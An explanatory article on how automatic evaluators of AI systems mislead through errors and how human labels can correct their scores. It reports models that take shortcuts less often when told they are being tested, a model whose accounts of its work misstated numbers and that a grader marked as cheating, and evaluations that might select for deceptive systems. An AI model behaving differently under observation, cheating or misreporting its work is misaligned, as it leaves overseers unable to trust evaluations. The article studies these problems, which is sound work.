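# Dual-use risks of automatic evaluators of AI systems

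## Automatic evaluators and the two-sided argument about them

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores or ranks the outputs of an AI system without a person reading each one. The system under evaluation, the assistant, may be a chatbot that answers questions or an agent that uses websites and other software on a user's behalf. Developers use automatic evaluators because human review is slow and expensive, and human raters often disagree. The evaluator is now usually a language model itself. A developer sends it the assistant's answer with a prompt asking whether the answer is good.

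Automatic evaluators raise two worries. If an evaluator makes mistakes, people may come to trust an assistant that fails more often than its scores suggest. If it is accurate, developers can use it to build stronger assistants sooner, and some people will use those assistants for fraud, harassment or misinformation. Making an evaluator more accurate therefore reduces the risk of misplaced trust but increases the risk of misuse. This makes it a dual-use technology, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research ethics for language models, credits Hovy and Spruit with first raising dual use for language technology in 2016. They pointed out that such technology can help trace the origins of historic texts but can also endanger the anonymity of political dissenters.

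### One answer, judged twice

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a collection of assistants' answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. Someone wanted to know how much homeowners typically pay to build another story onto their home. The assistant looked up three passages and wrongly replied that they did not contain enough information to settle the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge the answer alone three times, and each time it reported no error. When they added the three passages, the same judge flagged the answer and cited the price range.

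The answer is fluent and cautious, and it declines to guess, so it looks acceptable on its face. A developer who ran just the answer-only check would have counted it as a success. Across thousands of answers, the average score hides mistakes like this, and nobody traces that average back to the individual cases.

### Kinds of evaluator and uses of a score

The model in this example is a judge, a language model prompted or trained to evaluate answers. A judge can score one answer, choose between two, or pick the best of several. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes FLAMe, a family of judges trained on more than five million human judgments from earlier research. In one item, the judge must decide whether a news article supports every detail of a summary. The summary describes a Henry Moore sculpture of a woman sitting on a concrete plinth, but the article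 never mentions a plinth, so the right output is "No".

A reward model gives an answer a score, usually a prediction of how strongly people would prefer it, which a training algorithm or selection step then uses. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct, for instance by running a program against tests or comparing a result with a known answer. A harm classifier sorts outputs into harmful and harmless, regardless of quality. Simulated users are language models that play the human side of a test conversation. They fit less neatly among evaluators because they may not produce a score, but their behavior affects the score the assistant gets. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users were more cooperative than real people, so benchmarks overestimated the agents' performance.

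The boundaries between these are loose. A judge becomes a reward model as soon as a developer trains on its scores.

Developers use an evaluator's scores in four ways. They report the scores in papers, on leaderboards and in decisions about release. They choose among outputs, as in best-of-n selection, where the assistant generates n outputs and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. They train the assistant, either by using high-scoring outputs as examples or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant toward outputs that score higher. They also block low-scoring outputs before anyone sees them.

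CodeGen-16B, a code-writing model, made ten attempts at each of a set of Python problems, and Vu and colleagues used the evaluator FLAMe to pick one attempt per problem through a round-robin tournament. The share of problems solved rose from 21.2% to 31.1%, while a perfect evaluator would have reached 46.9%. The whole gain came from the evaluator, since CodeGen-16B itself did not change.

The same evaluator can usually serve several of these uses. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), who tested judges for web agents in *AgentRewardBench*, expected accurate judges to measure progress on new tasks, produce training examples for smaller models and supply rewards for reinforcement learning. A researcher who publishes a judge for measurement has therefore also published a tool for training models.

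### How an evaluator errs

Two rates describe an evaluator's errors. The true acceptance rate is the share of good outputs it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts. A perfect evaluator would have rates of 100% and 0%, respectively. For a harm classifier, "good" means harmless and "accept" means let through.

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 recorded runs by web agents, then compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those labels. In one false acceptance, the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent only put the right cereal in the cart, but the judge recorded a completed purchase. Evaluators also reject good work. One fixed rule rejected a correct answer because the agent replied in a full sentence instead of with just the words "Acadia National Park". The fixed rules that came with the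 benchmarks accepted 55.9% of the runs that experts counted as successful, while a judge built on GPT-4o accepted 83.1%.

Many papers instead report precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good. No judge in *AgentRewardBench* got above 70%, so about three in ten of the runs that even the best judges accepted were failures. Precision doesn't give the false acceptance rate directly, because it also depends on how many of the outputs were good. Papers also differ in what they call these figures. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses "true positive rate" for a precision, since it measures a share of the runs that its evaluator had flagged.

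### The argument, premise by premise

The argument about trust can be set out in four steps:

1. People decide whether to release, buy or rely on an assistant partly by its scores.
2. The evaluator accepts enough bad outputs that the scores overstate how often the assistant succeeds.
3. The people who read the scores do not know this, or do not allow for it. *(The argument depends on this premise.)*
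4. So they rely on the assistant in cases where it fails.

Research on evaluators has mostly examined the claim that scores are inflated, and there is plenty of evidence that judges err. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records of research agents at work, planted a single fault in a copy of each, and checked whether a judge scored the original higher. Even the best judges did so less than 55% of the time overall. Ties counted as misses, so a rate near 50% does not mean the judges were guessing. Evaluators can also score an agent too low. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, experts found that an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time, while the GPT-4o judge estimated 50.0% and the fixed rules 25.6%. An evaluator that scores too low, as the fixed rules did, would make people trust the agent too little.

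The premise about readers has had much less attention. These studies test judges, not the managers, customers or regulators who see the resulting numbers. A reader who knew both acceptance rates could correct the score with simple arithmetic, and a flawed evaluator would then do little harm. The size of this risk therefore depends on what people believe about an evaluator as well as on how often it errs.

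The argument about misuse has a different shape:

1. An accurate evaluator lets developers select outputs and train assistants without waiting for human raters.
2. Developers therefore get more capable assistants sooner than they otherwise would.
3. With these assistants, people who commit fraud, harass others or spread misinformation do more harm than they could with the tools they already have. *(The argument depends on this premise.)*
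4. So a better evaluator adds to the harm.

The CodeGen-16B result supports the step from evaluator to capability, at least for selection. Many researchers also hold that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it, which some call verifier's law. The premise about harm needs separate evidence of uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with a tool than with what was already available. General progress in capability doesn't establish uplift. For example, a scammer whose current model already writes fluent letters gains little from a new one that is better at algebra.

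AI assistants can carry out harmful tasks. In *SafeArena*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) gave web agents 250 harmful tasks in categories that included misinformation, harassment and cybercrime, and the agent running on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of them. That figure measures what one agent could do in early 2025. It doesn't show how much an evaluator helped the developers build that ability, or how much a criminal would have managed without the agent.

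### Accurate about skill, blind to harm

An evaluator can pose both risks at once, because it can be accurate about one property and inaccurate about another. The argument about misuse applies to the properties it judges accurately, and the argument about trust applies to those it gets wrong.

*AgentRewardBench* contains a mild case. Besides testing judges from earlier work, which ruled only on success, Lù and colleagues wrote a simple judge of their own and ran it on several language models. It had to decide, in a single pass, whether the agent had succeeded, whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether the agent had gone around in circles. The judge built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did quite well on success and very well on repetition. On side effects it did badly:

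| Question put to the judge | Share of real cases it found | Share of its "yes" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent succeed? | 81.6% | 68.8% |
| Did it repeat itself without progress? | 94.9% | 82.8% |
| Did it risk side effects? | 34.7% | 14.0% |

The GPT-4o judge caught 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but it flagged so many other runs that only 7.7% of its warnings were right. Lù and colleagues considered even the success verdicts too imprecise to train on. But suppose a later judge got better at detecting success and not side effects, and a developer used its success verdicts to train an agent and its side-effect verdicts to check that the agent was safe. The training would make the agent more capable, but the safety check would be very unreliable, so the developer would believe without good reason that the agent was careful.

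Side effects in this sense are actions like buying products the user didn't ask for, which are very different from fraud. But the same structure applies to harmful tasks. A success judge checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal, so if the goal is to post a false story on a forum, a well-written post on the right page counts as a success.

This blindness depends largely on the information a judge is given. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a harm judge, also running on GPT-4o, that received written notes for each task. Its agreement with human labels was 0.945 on one agent and 0.864 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But writing such notes requires knowing what the harm looks like, and people don't always agree about that. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, agreement among human annotators was only 0.453.

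The opposite gap can arise when an agent earns a good safety score by doing nothing at a risky moment, although it was merely unable to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, starts from this problem. A buyer who reads such a score as evidence of good judgment is overconfident in the way that the argument about trust describes, and the next, more capable version of the agent may not be safe.

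### Where the two halves come from

The nearest thing to a joint statement of both risks predates most of these papers, and it concerns evaluations in general, whether a person or a program does the scoring. Elliot McKernon, writing up ideas of Justin Shovelain for the research group Convergence Analysis in *Improving the safety of AI evals* (2023), listed six ways in which evaluating AI systems could reduce safety:

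- An evaluation may teach a system to deceive, if deception is how it passes.
- An evaluation may filter for deceptive systems, by failing the honest but misaligned ones and passing the dishonest ones.
- It may supply an optimization target that developers, or the system itself, use to increase capabilities.
- It may make people overconfident and reckless.
- Developers may use up their evaluations too early, since a system can learn from each one.
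- Tests that prompt a system to behave dangerously may produce the very danger they are meant to study.

McKernon explains more specifically than most how evaluations could cause overconfidence. If an organization certified AI systems, people might deploy the certified ones with fewer precautions than uncertified ones, which could lower safety overall. Companies would also have a reason to prefer quick, lax tests. He thought that in 2023 most people, including the developers of evaluations, knew how weak the tests were, so overconfidence might become significant only if the perceived strength of evaluations grew faster than their actual strength. This restates the premise about readers in a measurable form. His example of an optimization target was OpenAI's testing of GPT-3 on translation. He was concerned about misaligned and very powerful systems, and didn't mention fraud, harassment or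 misinformation.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contains milder versions of both ideas. It describes evaluation as guiding "hill climbing" toward better performance, which it treats as a benefit, and it recommends caution in interpreting the results because evaluation is always incomplete.

Papers that introduce or test automatic evaluators mostly cover one side of the argument, which is whether people can trust the evaluators. Vu and colleagues list as new risks that their judges may inherit and amplify human raters' biases, and that overreliance may automate decisions that need human understanding and empathy. They don't list misuse of the assistants that FLAMe could improve, although their own experiment with CodeGen-16B shows the improvement. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a test of judges on software tool calls, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) warn that practitioners who don't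 know the judges' limits may certify wrong outputs as correct, and they mention energy grids and healthcare. They use "dual use" to mean that someone could use their analysis of the judges' failures to game an evaluation, and they left open whether the same failures would matter in training. *Time to REFLECT* is also mainly about whether anyone should trust the judges, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* is mainly about the damage that a badly informed judge does to the system it is supposed to correct.

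Other papers apply the same warning to particular cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues against letting any automated judge make consequential decisions alone. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence, which gives people a way to get flawed work approved. *KnowSim* (2026), which uses simulated users to test how well assistants explain things, found that the assistant best suited to advanced users served novices poorly, so a developer who chose by the overall score could disadvantage novices.

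The misuse side of the argument appears mainly in papers on agents. *AssistantBench* (2024), a set of web tasks, notes that capable agents could help malicious users spread fake news automatically. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) is more relevant to evaluators because it trains agents in copies of real websites, where programs check whether each task succeeded. Its impact statement acknowledges that people could use such techniques to build agents for account abuse and manipulating online services. It attributes that risk to the copied websites and the training, but counts the checking programs among the safeguards because developers can write safety limits into them.

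Papers on simulated users are the most explicit about misuse. *KAUCUS* (2024) mentions fake news, and *Prompts versus Rules* (2026), which adds hesitations and interruptions to simulated callers, mentions spam and social-engineering calls that sound more human. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) says more generally that realistic simulation could make deceptive systems more convincing. In these cases, a scammer could use the simulated user directly, rather than an assistant improved with it.

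None of these evaluator papers connects the two halves of the argument and names fraud, harassment or misinformation as the result. *AgentRewardBench* would have been a natural place to do so. It expresses hope that judges will eventually supply training rewards, though it finds the existing ones too imprecise for that. Six of its authors had also co-written *SafeArena*, which includes tasks on harassment and misinformation, a month earlier. Yet *AgentRewardBench* has no ethics or impact statement. The two-sided argument is therefore best read as a combination of claims from separate literatures. The link between them, that a better evaluator leads to a better assistant and so to more harm, has received the least scrutiny.

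Publishing rules may explain some of the gap. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives its authors a checklist, which *PACE* (2026) reprints. It asks them to consider harms from a technology working as intended, giving incorrect results, or being misused. An evaluator that misleads people plainly falls under incorrect results. For misuse, the checklist asks authors to point out any "direct path" to a negative application, but they need not mention that a generic method for optimizing neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster. Someone who builds an evaluator could reasonably claim the same exemption. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) went further and reported no significant and immediate societal impact. Whether that is fair depends on how direct the path is from the evaluator to a harm. The path is much more direct for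 an evaluator that scores persuasiveness than for one that checks Python code.

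## How a judge's errors become false confidence in an assistant

A pass rate is the share of an assistant's answers that an evaluator accepts. It includes bad answers accepted by mistake as well as good ones, and the published figure doesn't show how many there are of each. How misleading the figure is depends on how good the assistant is and on how often the evaluator accepts bad answers and rejects good ones.

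### From two error rates to one score

Let p be the true share of good answers. The evaluator accepts a fraction t of these, its true acceptance rate, so they add p·t to the pass rate. The other answers, a share of 1 − p, are bad. The evaluator accepts a fraction f of those, its false acceptance rate, and they add (1 − p)·f. The reported pass rate s is the sum:

s = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers are good, and a judge accepts 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 665 of the 700 good ones and 120 of the 300 bad ones, so the reported pass rate is 78.5%. The 35 good answers it rejected offset only part of the effect of the 120 bad ones it accepted. The reported pass rate is higher than the true share of good answers whenever the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects.

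Now suppose a new version of the assistant makes the same mistakes but writes them up better. The judge accepts 60% of the bad answers, or 180 instead of 120, and the pass rate rises to 84.5%, even though the assistant is right as often as before. A developer who assumed the judge's error rates had stayed the same would conclude from the six-point rise that good answers had increased from 70% to about 81%.

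The size of the distortion varies with the assistant. With t still at 95%, the formula gives these pass rates:

| True share of good answers | Reported if the judge accepts 40% of bad answers | Reported if it accepts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.5% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 91.5% |

Weak assistants gain the most from the judge's errors because they give it more bad answers to miss. The errors also shrink the gaps between scores. The best and worst assistants in the table are truly 60 points apart, but their reported scores differ by 33 points in the first case and 21 in the second, because each point of real improvement adds only t − f points to the score. If a judge accepts good and bad answers at the same rate, t − f is zero and every assistant gets the same score.

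Calculating p from s requires knowing t and f, which change with the answers the judge evaluates.

### Safety judges and changes of style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether a change of style alone changes these rates. They used four openly available judges that decide whether an answer is harmful, and 100 answers that people had already labeled, half of them as harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as bullet points, as a news item and as a story. A person then labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether an answer was harmful.

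Here the false acceptance rate is the share of harmful answers judged safe, which Eiras and colleagues call the false negative rate. The largest change was for the judge published with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, whose false acceptance rate rose by 0.24 when the answers read like stories. The last two columns below apply the pass-rate formula to the error rates Eiras and colleagues reported. A perfect judge would show 50% in both.

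| Judge | Harmful answers accepted, original style | Harmful answers accepted, as stories | All answers judged safe, original style | All answers judged safe, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 45% | 61% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 45% | 53% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 46% | 42% |

A developer who used the HarmBench judge to compare a plain-spoken assistant with one that tells stories could conclude that the second was 16 points safer, when the two were equally harmful. LLaMA Guard 3 shifted slightly in the opposite direction, and bullet points made all four judges a little more accurate. The sample had only 50 harmful answers, so each one moves the rate by two points. WildGuard's rise comes from five answers, while the HarmBench result comes from 12, which is harder to attribute to chance. Nobody was trying to mislead the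 judges in this part of the study, and text added to an answer for that purpose can produce much larger errors.

*Know Thy Judge* changed one thing at a time. In practice, the material developers use a judge on differs in several ways at once from the material they validated it on, which is known as distribution shift. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with far more human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with various techniques for getting around refusals. People labeled 6,642 of the outputs that a first judge had flagged as harmful, and rated 5,205 of them harmless.

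The researchers then ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench judge had been right on 83% of Eiras and colleagues' original sample, but here, when the requests were put directly, it was right on as few as 45% of the outputs from one model and 58% of those from another.

These figures describe hard cases, because people labeled only outputs that the first judge had flagged as unsafe. Most outputs in such tests are plain refusals, which any judge can recognize, so accuracy across all outputs would be much higher. The errors that the paper documents most fully are false alarms, which make an assistant look less safe than it is. The paper is therefore weaker evidence of false reassurance than its title suggests, though it is stronger evidence that a judge's published accuracy may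 not hold for a new assistant or a new kind of test. False alarms can also distort comparisons. On one model, the technique that seemed best at getting around refusals was the worst once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

### Judging without an answer key

Harmfulness is partly a matter of opinion, so some disagreement between judges and people is unavoidable. Verma and colleagues instead chose a task with a checkable answer. An assistant receives a request and a list of software tools, and has to plan which tools to call and in what order. The researchers had a verified sequence of calls for each of 3,808 synthetic requests. Six judges marked the plans of five assistants, both with and without seeing that sequence, and the researchers compared these marks with those of a fixed scoring program.

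On the hardest requests, without the verified sequence, the judges' agreement with the program was mostly between 77% and 82%. The largest commercial models did hardly better than a much smaller open one. The percentage measures how close a judge's marks are to the program's, so a judge at 80% is off by a fifth of the scale on average. Judges could give no marks, half marks or full marks on each of four criteria, and a judge whose marks had nothing to do with the plans would be expected to get 50%.

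Outside the band, agreement was only 69% to 73% on the weakest assistant's plans, and 83% to 85% on those of a much larger one. This was partly because the judges' instructions made full marks the default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 5.6 and 4.1 points for the two weakest assistants, and by at most one point for the other three. The formula predicts this pattern, because leniency matters much more when most plans are wrong than when most are right.

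Access to the verified sequence didn't always help. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program less when they had the sequence, because they marked down workable plans that ordered the steps differently.

Many tasks have no verified answer to supply. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

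Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time, while guessing would agree 50% of the time. Of the models Baig and colleagues tested, the best, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst about 41%. Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and every other model was within two standard deviations of chance.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also focused too much on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs written in response to the same question, the models improved by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. An assistant that learned to address the prompt neatly would therefore look like a better researcher to these judges than to experienced people.

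*TASTE* is an imperfect standard, though, because it measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More computation did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. But a developer who used one of the near-chance models to rank research proposals today would learn very little from the ranking.

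### When the user is simulated too

Conversational tests add another source of error because a language model may play the user as well as score the assistant. If the simulated user is too easily satisfied, bad work counts as success and f rises.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on math problems or documents and then rated them. The researchers reran these tasks with simulated users and had a language model rate the assistants. Simulated users given only basic information about the person and the task wrote long, polite messages, unlike those of real people. The resulting ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adding a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences or writing style raised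 the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

These are good results for a method that cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation, but they support only limited use of it. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups of conversations, so individual differences largely averaged out. Yet when two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases. The profiles also came from the real conversations, which a developer testing a new product may not have. Finally, a rank correlation doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. If a simulated user added two points to every assistant's rating, the correlation would stay the same.

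*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that simulated users are reliable for comparing assistants. The researchers replayed real work sessions with simulated users and planted ten faults, one at a time. In some replays, the simulated user pursued the wrong goal or stopped too early. In others, it had instructions to approve broken work, or to favor one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. Zhou and colleagues then checked whether existing methods for evaluating simulated users detected the faults.

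Methods adapted from *SimulatorArena* and two other projects detected six, five and six of the ten faults, respectively. The test was lenient, since a method got credit if any one of its measures fell reliably. All three missed the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranking. Their combined scores were higher for the simulated users that approved broken work than for the unmodified ones.

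A simulated user that approves broken work raises f for every assistant, while a biased one raises it mainly for the assistant it is biased toward, which also distorts comparisons between assistants. A developer might also have checked the simulated user beforehand and found no problems. Zhou and colleagues' method caught all ten faults, but they designed it in response to the gaps that these faults had exposed. Trying it on faults that someone else chose would be a better test.

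### Why noise can look like certainty

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) show in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* why unreliable verdicts can still produce a ranking that looks stable. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each assistant's answer with a baseline model's. They asked four judges to rate the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict.

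If a judge bases its overall verdict on the five criteria, its ratings on them should predict that verdict. On average, the ratings left about 55% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. The figure was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and as high as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Ratings on most of the criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so an answer rated highly on style was usually rated highly on safety too.

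Unexplained variation in a judge's scores could reflect a real merit that the criteria leave out, rather than error. These models are also older, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But a buyer who assumed the score measured the benchmark's criteria would have been largely wrong.

The published ranking shows little of this. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into ratings with a method like the one used to rate chess players. It treats each verdict as a win or a loss, gives strong preferences extra weight, and fits a single number to each assistant's strength. These numbers hide contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When Feuer and colleagues repeated their analysis on the converted ratings, almost nothing remained unexplained.

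Even without such a conversion, large samples can make a biased score look precise. If the judge from the first example marks 1,000 answers and reports 78.5%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 81%. With 10,000 answers, it narrows to between 77.7% and 79.3%. The true figure, 70%, lies outside both intervals, and the larger sample rules it out more firmly. The interval accounts for chance in which answers were sampled, but not for a judge that consistently accepts 40% of the bad ones. A larger sample tends to average out random errors, but it doesn't reduce a consistent leniency toward well-written mistakes.

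### What people do with an automatic verdict

A judge's errors do harm only when somebody relies on its score. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when there is good reason to reject it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how strong this bias can be. Its 450 participants in Germany had to go through a simulated social media feed, report the illegal posts and choose the legal provision that each one violated. A third worked without help, and the others had an AI aid that was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

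Half of the people with an aid saw a single highlighted provision and a short reason for it. They chose correctly 86.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. The other half saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. They chose correctly 82.0% of the time when the aid was right and 74.0% when it was wrong, even though the wrong provision was the same as for the first group and came with the stronger arguments. Reading the arguments took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared to 204.

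People lost more accuracy when the suggested provision was close to the correct one than when it was irrelevant. In the pass-rate example, the harm also comes from bad answers that look nearly right.

The single highlighted provision resembles a judge's output, which is typically one verdict and a brief justification. But the participants were deciding about individual posts that they could read for themselves. A manager who sees that an assistant passed 78.5% of its tests usually has no answers to inspect, and so has fewer chances to notice a mistake. However, a manager about to spend a large sum may be more suspicious than someone doing a short paid task online, and can ask for a trial.

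Sekwenz and colleagues didn't show anyone an evaluator's score, so their experiment doesn't directly test the premise about readers. We can't tell from it whether a buyer who sees a score of 78.5% expects that share of answers to be good, or whether a note about the judge's error rates would change the buyer's decision. A direct test could give several groups the same assistant with different reported scores, tell one group how often the judge accepts bad answers, and record how often each group checks the assistant's work before using it.

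People can also dismiss a verdict that is correct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) discusses runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. When the author skimmed the runs, the model's descriptions of its work seemed so honest that the author suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code, and that the difference mattered. Someone who read only the descriptions would have overruled the grader and accepted the bad work.

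### Assistants that suspect a test

The formula assumes that p is the same during the test and afterwards. If an assistant behaves differently when it detects a test, this assumption is false, and even a judge that makes no mistakes can give a misleading score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this lack of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

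peralice tried a simple version of this experiment. In one test environment that offered a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. A perfect judge would have passed 93% of the runs with that line and 66% of those without it, and both figures would have been correct. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

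It is less clear how common this is in formal safety testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

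## What human labels and additional judges can repair

A developer who knows how often a judge accepts good answers, and how often it accepts bad ones, can undo the distortion in its score. Solving the pass-rate formula for p, the true share of good answers, gives:

p = (s − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example, the judge accepted 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, which gave a pass rate of 78.5%. The corrected estimate is (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), which equals the true rate of 70%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

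The next version scored 84.5% without being right more often. Correcting that score with the old error rates gives 0.445 / 0.55, the mistaken 81% of the earlier example. The judge accepted 60% of this version's bad answers, so the right calculation is (0.845 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), which again gives 70%. A real improvement to 81% would also have produced a score of 84.5%, so people have to label some of the new version's answers to tell the two cases apart.

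### Why error rates don't transfer between assistants

Human labels are expensive, so researchers may want to reuse a judge's old error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that reuse is sound if the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is correct, and not on which assistant wrote it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. But the judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a t − f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In the raw scores, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval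 of 19 to 49. The correction therefore increased the error, and the interval gave no sign of this because it included only values that put Gemma well behind.

The formula divides by t − f, so any mismatch in the error rates distorts the estimate more when the judge is weaker. When t − f is 0.09, one point of error in the pass rate becomes 11 points in the estimate. Checking t − f for each model first would have exposed the problem in biology, but this check can miss errors. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and their t − f values differed by no more than chance could explain. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

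One likely cause is that judges make some of the same mistakes as the assistants they evaluate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared to the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. The study also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. That judge overrated models less accurate than itself, since it counted their shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones.

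Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern when judges graded written answers without a key. They measured how much more often a judge and an assistant gave the same answer, right or wrong, than their accuracies would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to assistants more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

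### What 200 labels can support

Suppose the assistant has produced 10,000 answers and people label 200 of them, chosen at random. They find 140 good and 60 bad. The judge accepted 133 of the good answers and 24 of the bad ones, so its estimated acceptance rates are t = 133/140, or 95%, for good answers and f = 24/60, or 40%, for bad ones. Because the estimate of f rests on only 60 answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 52%.

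This uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. If the judge has scored n other answers, and people have labeled m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[ s(1 − s)/n + p²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (t − f)²

The three terms in the numerator come from the pass rate, the true acceptance rate and the false acceptance rate. Here the estimate is 70%, give or take 8.3 points. The pass rate contributes about 3% of the numerator, so having the judge score another million answers would barely narrow the interval. The raw score's interval was much narrower but did not contain the true value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

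However, the developer could have gotten a more precise score than the corrected one by ignoring the judge. The 200 labels alone give 70%, plus or minus 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally reliable on good and bad answers has to be right on at least 85% of both before this correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' preferences between pairs of answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

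These calculations also treat the human labels as the truth. Experienced researchers often disagree on tasks like ranking research proposals, so a correction on such tasks can only bring the score closer to one group's opinion.

### Prediction-powered inference

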